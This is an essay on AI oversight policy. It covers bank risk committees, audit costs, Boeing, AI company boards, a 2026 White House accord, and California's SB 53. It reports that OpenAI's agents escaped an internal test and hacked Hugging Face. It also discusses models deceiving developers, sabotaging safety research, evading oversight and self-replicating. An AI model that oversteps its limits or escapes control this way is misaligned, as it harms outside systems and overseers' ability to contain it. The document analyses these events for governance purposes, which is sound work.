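Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They used annual filings to score the strength of each company's risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and if its directors had banking experience.

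Banks that scored well in 2006 went into the crisis with fewer risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. Over nine years of data, when a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk (how far its shares fell on the stock market's worst days) was 0.62 standard deviations lower the following year. The published version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), extended the data to 1995–2010 and again found lower tail risk at banks with higher scores, along with higher returns on assets.

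These differences are large, but the risk officers may not have caused them. A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans because its managers are cautious. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, 50 are cautious and 2% of their loans go bad, while the other 50 are bold and 6% of theirs do. Strong risk officers work at 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones, and have no effect on the loans. Banks with a strong officer still average 2.8% bad loans, against 5.2% for the rest. A legislator who saw only these averages might require every bank to hire a strong risk officer, which would not reduce bad loans.

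Ellul and Yerramilli call this problem the risk-culture hypothesis and tried to address it in two ways. First, they compared each bank with itself in other years, which rules out a constant culture as the explanation but not a change in culture. For example, a new chief executive might sell the risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. Second, they used each bank's figures from three or more years earlier to predict the strength of its controls, and found that stronger predicted controls went with lower risk. However, this method assumes that the older figures have no other link to present risk once the model allows for recent years, which is hard to verify.

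### When Congress required a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to an experiment because it required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2024) compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, which should otherwise be much alike. They also compared banks that had to create a committee with banks that already had one. Neither comparison showed that the requirement had reduced risk.

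*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about the reluctant banks. Banks that had set up a committee voluntarily before 2010 did have lower tail risk, though their share prices were more volatile overall. Among these banks, those whose committee members had more expertise in risk had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took.

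The researchers also looked at how banks fared in the crisis itself. Of the 61 large banks in their sample in 2006, the 24 with a risk committee did no better than the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, because the two teams measured different things. The committee measure counts any bank with a committee, even if its members lack expertise and meet only twice a year, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's index is mostly based on who holds the risk jobs and how much standing they have. The samples are also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

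Interviews with the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees suggest one reason a required committee might disappoint. The chairs said that regulatory matters took up 54% of their meeting time on average. If a committee meets for three hours eight times a year, that leaves about 11 hours a year for everything else. The chairs also said they rarely disagreed with managers about risk policy, rating the frequency at 1.7 on a five-point scale where 1 meant never. This could mean that managers bring them sensible proposals, or that the committees are too easily satisfied, which the chairs are unlikely to say.

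Some evidence points the other way. *Risk governance*, a paper in Cranfield University's archive, examines US bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards. It links boards' adoption of formal practices for setting how much risk the bank would take to better performance and changes in tail risk. Writing down a limit may do more than appointing people to discuss it. But boards that adopt such practices may be the ones that would have improved anyway.

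### The price of auditing controls

The best cost figures for outside audits of controls come from audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers of listed companies to assess their companies' controls over financial reporting every year, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. Congress later exempted many small and young companies from the outside audit.

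In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption from audits of internal controls. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Auditors rarely bill separately for the controls work, so the office used the rise in the whole fee as a proxy. It warns that its sample may not represent other companies.

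Audit fees don't cover the full cost, because employees also have to document the controls and answer the auditors' questions. In a survey that GAO cites, companies with revenues of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance, and companies above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, $1 million is 0.1% of revenue, while for one with revenue of $50 billion, $1.8 million is less than 0.004%.

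Audit costs weigh most heavily on small companies. An early GAO report, as described in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. Frank Watanabe, who runs the drug company Arcutis, told Congress in 2025 that section 404(b) had cost the company about $11 million since 2021, roughly the price of a large mid-stage clinical trial, according to Bio.News' *Onerous 404(b) reporting requirements crushing small biotechs*. That figure is far above the typical cost. Bio.News belongs to the biotech industry's lobby, which wants the rule relaxed.

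Reduced innovation may harm companies more than the expense of the audits. In testimony at the same hearing, Allen (2025) presented evidence that the audits may reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young firms of any size. An exemption based on size would therefore miss some companies that the rule hurts. This seems relevant to AI, where a company can be a few years old and already worth billions.

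GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their published accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. Audits may work better than this suggests, because the sample excludes companies that fixed their controls after an audit and never published inaccurate accounts. Still, a favourable opinion doesn't mean that nothing is wrong.

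Financial auditors work to detailed standards that they have refined for decades. Auditors of AI safety controls have much less guidance, so the first of these audits could well be more expensive and miss more problems.

### Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

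In a 2021 ruling on a shareholder lawsuit, the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn described a Boeing board that had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it, and no formal way for employees to bring safety complaints to the directors. Boeing had compliance staff, an outside auditor, and a board audit committee whose duties included risk, but Zurn described the committee as concentrating on financial risks. She ruled before any trial, so she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, though they had based many of them on Boeing's own board papers. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which the directors' insurers paid.

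It isn't clear that a safety committee would have prevented the crashes. Boeing's engineers had classed an MCAS failure as less dangerous than it was, and a committee might have accepted their assessment. Boeing set up an aerospace safety committee in August 2019, after the crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The following month, experts reviewing Boeing for the US aviation regulator reported a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. The committee may have caught other faults that outsiders never heard about, but after more than four years it evidently had not given Boeing reliable control of its factories.

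Directors of an AI developer could easily believe they are supervising risk because they receive papers on privacy, lawsuits and financial controls, even if nobody tells them what the company's AI agents did last month.

### Boards at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the formal power that safety advocates would want a board to have. They ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and most had no shares in it. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

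A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, though people often describe it as a fight over AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The episode is better evidence about the board's power than about safety. Directors can't easily enforce a decision if the staff and the main investor can take the business elsewhere, and it is harder still if they don't explain their reasons.

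In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left that September, when it became an independent board committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter and had the power to delay a release. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep this arrangement when it restructured in 2025.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee's power to delay releases did not help, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some employees knew enough to warn executives, but the warnings went no further because those executives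 had reasons to continue. The remedy would be to let staff take such warnings directly to the committee and to extend its authority to internal training and testing.

Later that month OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This shows that the company can stop a launch, but it doesn't show whether its committee can. The explanation quoted earlier came from the manager in charge of safety systems, and managers may have made the decision before the directors had to.

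Anthropic instead tries to influence who sits on the board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023, is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trust chose the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Trustees who don't own shares should find it easier to accept a costly delay. However, they choose directors but don't supervise the work themselves, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without their consent. Basu mentions a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Nobody has yet seen the trust's directors block something that would cost shareholders a noticeable part of that.

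### The White House accord and the law in Illinois

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

1. Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
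2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

These are close to the roles banks use, except that the accord doesn't call for a chief risk officer. The accord also covers training, where OpenAI's trouble began. But it is voluntary, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start". Some important companies are missing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

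The vaguest word in the accord is "independent". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't say who is qualified to do an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess a few minor ones, then publish the favourable report. Desai's objection is sound, though her company sells AI audits and would gain from strict rules about who may do them. The word is also a problem in the fourth layer. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could remove any director on an independent committee there.

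Illinois will require annual safety audits from 2028, so developers will no longer choose whether to have them. In October 2026, California's governor signed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. If the process works, it could produce some qualified firms before the Illinois requirement begins. Crowell & Moring also mention the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that includes outside evaluation and corporate governance rules, and a federal task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

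Private bodies have started offering audits too. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Quarterly tests make sense because a developer may replace its main model several times between annual audits.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Shared standards could give auditors firmer criteria, but rivals who meet to set them risk breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

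### What extra layers can do to a company

People who share responsibility for a check may each do less of it. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch half of all serious problems. Together they miss 12.5%. If each relaxes because the other two are there, and catches only 20%, together they miss 51%, slightly more than one careful reviewer would alone. A company can reduce this risk by giving each reviewer a different job and naming the person who has to fix each fault.

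A related danger is box-ticking, where staff do what the auditors measure and neglect the rest. If auditors measure the share of alarms that staff answer within an hour, a manager can improve the figure by making the alarms less sensitive. The auditors would also have to check what the alarms missed, which takes more skill than measuring response times.

A committee whose directors meet every six weeks can also delay a company's response to an emergency, such as an agent attacking someone's server. It is sensible to let the engineer on duty stop any run immediately, and to require the committee's approval only for restarting the riskiest runs. An unnecessary stop then wastes some computing time, and a slow committee delays only the restart.

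Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who judge them, which creates a conflict of interest. An auditor who earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years could lose $30 million by reporting problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

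This is much stronger evidence than the bank studies because the factories were randomly assigned to the new system, though it doesn't show which of the changes mattered most. Rechecking would be harder in AI, since measuring smoke from a chimney is far easier than judging whether a developer can contain its agents. But legislators could copy the payment and assignment rules almost unchanged, and neither rule requires agreement about how dangerous AI is.

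### Judging the committee and the audit separately

| Question | Board risk committee | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with what? | Oversight by the full board | Internal audit alone |
| In which futures does it lose, and how much? | Slow progress, by the cost of running it; any future in which it holds up an urgent decision | Slow progress, by most of its cost, which weighs heaviest on small developers |
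| What does it cost in full? | Directors' fees, a few expert staff, and managers' time | Fees, staff time, extra records, and legal exposure if the findings are bad |
| What side effects has it? | Other directors may stop asking about safety | Box-ticking; soft opinions; customers who mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement |
| Can it be undone, and what else could the effort buy? | Easily; the money could pay for more internal auditors | Easily if voluntary, slowly if the law requires it; the same specialists could test models |

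A board risk committee at a large developer would cost a few million dollars a year even with its own expert staff, so little would be lost if AI progress is slow. In the other two futures, the committee could do a great deal of good by stopping one reckless training run. It is therefore low-regret, provided its members understand AI, hear from staff directly and have authority over internal use. Without those conditions, it would resemble the committees that Congress forced on reluctant banks and would most likely produce a small loss in every future.

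Suppose the audit's full cost is $5 million a year, the chance of a serious failure of controls is 5% a year, and auditors catch one such failure in three early enough to prevent it. The first two figures are invented, and the third is borrowed loosely from the accounting study. The audit then breaks even if a failure would do $300 million of damage. An agent that escaped and attacked hospitals or banks could easily do that much. If progress is slow, and the risk is a 1% chance a year of a $50 million failure, the audit prevents about $170,000 of damage a year on average, far less than it costs.

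A yearly audit that costs $5 million would take 0.01% of revenue at a developer with $50 billion in revenue, so it is low-regret there if the auditor is competent and doesn't fear losing the contract. At a company with $20 million in revenue, the same audit would take a quarter of revenue. Such a company is unlikely to train frontier models, and it could get much of the benefit by having an outsider check a few of its most important controls every two or three years.

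## Publication duties and whistleblower protection in California's frontier AI law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety policies and follow them. It also protects some employees who report dangers. Its sponsors called it "low-burden", which is probably right for a company with billions in revenue. Its benefits are harder to find. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without triggering any of the law's disclosure rules, and when California sued the company in November, news reports named only older laws as the grounds.

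### How the bill became cheap

The first attempt, SB 1047, would have required much more of developers. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down, and outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and adapt as the technology changed.

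He then asked a group of academics for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They did not endorse any particular bill. Their motto was "trust but verify", and they named three main ways to make developers more transparent: whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, and public information.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on this advice. Industry groups objected, and legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The table shows some of the changes listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

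| Provision | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue that triggers the strict duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Largest fine per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

These cuts made the law cheaper but also removed some of its benefits. Suppose a full version costs $6 million and prevents $60 million of damage if misuse becomes serious, while a trimmed version costs $2 million and prevents $5 million. The trimmed version loses less if progress is slow, but if misuse becomes serious, its net benefit is only $3 million instead of $54 million. A low-regret measure has to gain a lot in some future, so a legislator who keeps cutting costs can end up with a law whose benefits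 are too small to qualify.

### Who has to publish what

The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duties below come from the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces.

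| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety policy | None required | Publish one that covers ten topics, follow it and review it every year |
| Internal use of models | No regular report | Confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
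| Honesty | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | The same, and none about whether it follows its policy |
| Fines under this part of the law | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A catastrophic risk here means one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ten topics include how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it prevents theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The law doesn't set a standard for any of these. A company can choose its own danger thresholds, and it can satisfy the reporting duty with the system card it may already publish.

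The computing threshold alone excludes nearly all small firms. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost about $69 million, and somewhat smaller companies could cross the threshold. The revenue test would still exempt them from most of the compliance work.

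Both tests can miss a dangerous company. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales would face only the basic duties, however capable its models were. A model trained on a narrow set of biological data might help someone make a weapon even if its training used far less computing power than the threshold. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a similar complaint about an earlier threshold based on the cost of computing, saying it could cover harmless systems and miss smaller ones that posed real risks. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but can't change them itself.

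### What whole laws cost

The official estimates for SB 53 cover the state's costs but not the companies'. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports costs of $1.1 million for the state's Department of Justice in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year afterwards, mostly for eight staff. The department said it could not do the work without extra money. Its estimate includes reviewing incident reports, which the final law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services, so it may overstate the department's costs, and it omits those of the Office of Emergency Services. A separate $2.5 million estimate covers planning a public computing cluster, which has little to do with regulating developers.

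Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to work out which duties apply, decide what counts as "discovering" an incident, set up a channel for anonymous reports, identify which employees the law protects, and review the company's insurance. Most of this is administrative work. Suppose it requires six employees at $400,000 each and $600,000 of outside legal advice, for a total of $3 million a year. That would be 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.006% for one with $50 billion.

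If five large developers each spent that much and the state spent $2 million, the law would cost $17 million a year. To break even by preventing catastrophes of $1 billion, the smallest amount of property damage the law counts as catastrophic, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of one by 1.7 percentage points. That is a lot to ask of a publication rule. For a $50 billion catastrophe, a reduction of about one in 3,000 would be enough. (The company figures are invented, and developers that already publish most of this material would spend less.)

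A company that already complies with California's law should bear only part of this cost again under New York's RAISE Act. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as very similar, except that New York requires earlier incident reports and more detailed safety policies. The added cost therefore depends mainly on how much detail New York's officials demand.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models are likely to cost more than California's, because developers that sign the EU's voluntary code agree to give outside evaluators time with new models, while California only requires developers to report how far outside evaluators took part. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose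 models later, so these estimates don't cover what those rules cost a frontier developer.

### Many states, many laws

Companies often object that even state laws that are cheap to comply with become expensive if fifty states each write their own. Small costs do add up, as in the earlier example of ten measures, but how fast depends on how much the laws differ.

Suppose the documents for the first state cost $3 million. If nineteen more states pass similar laws, and each requires $100,000 of adjustments, the total is $4.9 million. If each requires different tests and formats at $1 million a state, the total is $22 million. A developer can also meet several similar laws at once by following the strictest. Conflicting laws are harder to handle, such as when one requires a company to publish something that another prohibits it from disclosing.

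SB 53 reduces some of this duplication. It stops California cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

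Anthropic backed the bill although it accepted much of the objection. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but argued that AI development would continue whether or not Washington had agreed on them. OpenAI now favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard. President Trump, by contrast, signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to leave AI unregulated and tell the states to do the same.

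The objection that state laws create a patchwork of different rules is a good reason for states to copy each other's wording, but a weaker reason to have no state laws while Congress is deadlocked. Even if every state passes the same text, several attorneys general could still investigate the same sentence in a company's safety policy and disagree about what it means.

### Waiting until software can comply

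In their work on automated compliance for the Institute for Law & AI, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier suggest that legislators could avoid early costs by passing a duty now that takes effect once software can carry it out cheaply and accurately.

Software could do some of the work under SB 53 well. It could draft a model's transparency report from test records, remind lawyers of deadlines, and compare engineers' actions with the safety policy. It could not decide how much risk a company should accept. If the software runs on the developer's own AI model, that model would be helping to write the report on its own dangers, which would be a bad arrangement in the loss-of-control future. Somebody would have to check its work, which would reduce the savings.

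Delay is also hard to justify for duties that are already cheap. In the invented example, putting SB 53 off for two years would save each large developer at most $6 million. The public would lose two years of safety policies and risk summaries, while legislators were complaining about how little evidence they had. The proposal makes more sense for duties that would be expensive today, or for extending publication rules to smaller companies, which a $3 million cost could ruin.

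### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety policy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber risk. The Midas Project said the policy required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

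OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the policy's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

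The dispute shows how publication can help, because The Midas Project made its case by comparing OpenAI's written promise with the company's account of the release. But OpenAI had published a safety policy before any law required it, so SB 53 added legal consequences more than new information.

The law could also make safety policies worse, because it lets companies write their own rules and then fines them for breaking those rules. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise of specific safeguards for every "High" model, so a careful lawyer will recommend the vaguer version. The law does make it harder to weaken a policy quietly, because a large developer has to publish any material change within 30 days and give reasons for it.

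The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, relaying a Politico report, says the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It wanted these incidents defined narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Its request could be sincere, or a way to influence rules it expected anyway. Either way, it is hard to argue that the present law goes too far when a company subject to it has asked for it to be extended.

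California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta also alleged that the company had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

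The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. Bonta said there were 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty under the older law would be at most $200,000, though the court could count them differently. If California wins, the case will suggest that older laws can cover conduct that the specialised one doesn't. But suing after an attack can't prevent it, so developers still need some way for problems to become known earlier.

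### Whom the law protects, and for what

Employees often learn of a danger before anyone else, but they may have good reasons to keep quiet. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law. This leaves a gap in AI, where an employee may see something dangerous that no law forbids. SB 53 partly fills the gap by protecting "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific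 and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

The next table shows how these rules apply to five hypothetical people. It also reflects California's general whistleblower law, which, as Kodama and Chen explain, protects every employee in the state who reports a violation of a statute.

| Who reports | What she reports | To whom | Does the law protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
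| Safety tester | A model that could help kill thousands | Attorney general | Yes, if her belief is reasonable |
| Saleswoman | A false public statement about safety tests | Attorney general | Yes, under the general law |
| Saleswoman | A dangerous training run that breaks no law | Attorney general | Probably not |
| Contractor who tests models | The same training run | Attorney general | Not under SB 53 |
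| Safety tester | The same training run | A newspaper | Not under SB 53 |

The third and fourth rows are the hardest to justify. An engineer who trains a model may notice a danger without being formally responsible for risk, and developers hire outside specialists because they may see what employees miss. Legislators may have wanted to limit complaints from people who don't understand the tests, but an attorney general can dismiss weak complaints and has no way to investigate those that people are afraid to make. The fifth row is more defensible, because a public disclosure could reveal how to misuse a model.

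A protected employee who is dismissed after making a report has a fairly strong case in court. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with directors and senior officers at least once a quarter, excluding any director or officer whom a report accuses. This could have mattered at OpenAI, where executives reportedly dismissed the internal safety warnings mentioned earlier, because the company would have had to share warnings sent through such a channel with its directors.

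### Evidence from corporate fraud

Research on fraud suggests that employees are worth listening to. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that employee was dismissed, left under pressure or ended up with very different duties.

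Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that these rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Still, rewards have some of the best evidence behind them, and SB 53 does not offer them.

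Legal protection alone has a weaker record. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly (2007) examined complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which sets the same two-step burden of proof as California's law. Employees won only 3.6% of the initial decisions in the first three years, and an AI company employee who knew this might well stay silent. Many complaints may have been weak, but Moberly argued that officials had also read the law too narrowly.

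Internal reporting channels look cheaper and possibly more useful. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used data from a company that runs reporting hotlines. They found that firms whose employees used the hotlines more faced about 7% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. The hotlines may not account for the whole difference, because employees probably report more at companies that already listen to them.

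Investigating false or mistaken reports costs money. A developer that receives 40 reports a year and spends 50 hours on each, at $200 an hour, would spend $400,000. Even if only one of those reports reveals a serious problem, the reporting channel pays for itself when finding that problem early saves more than $400,000. The Chamber of Progress worried that a vague definition of catastrophic risk would leave too much to whistleblowers' interpretation and penalise responsible developers. This could happen, but an employee's complaint only starts an inquiry, and a developer with good records should be able to answer most complaints.

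AI dangers will usually be harder to prove than fraud. An accountant can point to a false invoice, while a safety researcher may have only a worrying test result and a disagreement with her manager about what it means. The fraud studies therefore apply better to reports of false statements and broken safety policies than to warnings about an unprecedented loss of control.

### The five questions

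| Question | Publication duties | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with what? | What companies already publish voluntarily | General employment law and the company's own complaints procedure |
| In which futures does it lose, and how much? | Slow progress, by perhaps a few million dollars a year for each large developer | Slow progress at most, by the cost of investigating mistaken reports |
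| What does it cost in full? | Staff, lawyers, state officials and legal exposure | Hotline, investigations, lawsuits and some dismissals that become harder to carry out |
| What side effects has it? | Vaguer promises; details that could help rivals or attackers | Leaks of secrets; managers who stop sharing bad news with safety staff |
| Can it be undone, and what else could the effort buy? | The duty can end, but nobody can withdraw a published detail; the same staff could run tests | Yes, by changing the law or procedure; the same investigators could audit controls |

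The Chamber of Progress argued against the bill partly on the grounds that publication could endanger security, and pointed out that even describing a redaction could reveal sensitive information. The final law largely addresses this objection. A developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, and has to explain the redactions only as far as those same concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the company had used security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

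Publishing a safety policy is probably low-regret for a large developer. Little is lost if AI progress is slow, and if progress is faster, an outsider could notice a broken promise early enough for someone to act on it. This benefit depends on promises specific enough that an outsider can tell when they are broken, which SB 53 doesn't require. New York requires more detail, which might help.

Whistleblower protection, especially the internal reporting channel, comes closer to being no-regret. Even a company that expects no catastrophe benefits from learning that someone has faked a test result or ignored an alarm. Extending the protection to contractors and engineers would add some investigations but little expense, and would cover people who are likely to see a problem first. Rewards are riskier, because an employee hoping for a large payment might wait for a problem to grow before reporting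 it.

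## Promises to pause development

A developer that promises to pause agrees to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards are inadequate for the next model's capabilities. This looks like the least burdensome safety practice, because the developer gives up nothing unless that happens. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. That could well be true, though a company that wanted to continue would also have a motive to believe it. Short pauses to fix a known fault are much easier to defend. OpenAI made one in September 2026 that lasted 11 days.

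### What Anthropic promised

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2, which covered models that might give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Each level required stronger precautions, and Anthropic promised to pause training before a model needed precautions that were not yet in place. The promise also covered level 4, whose requirements Anthropic had not yet written.

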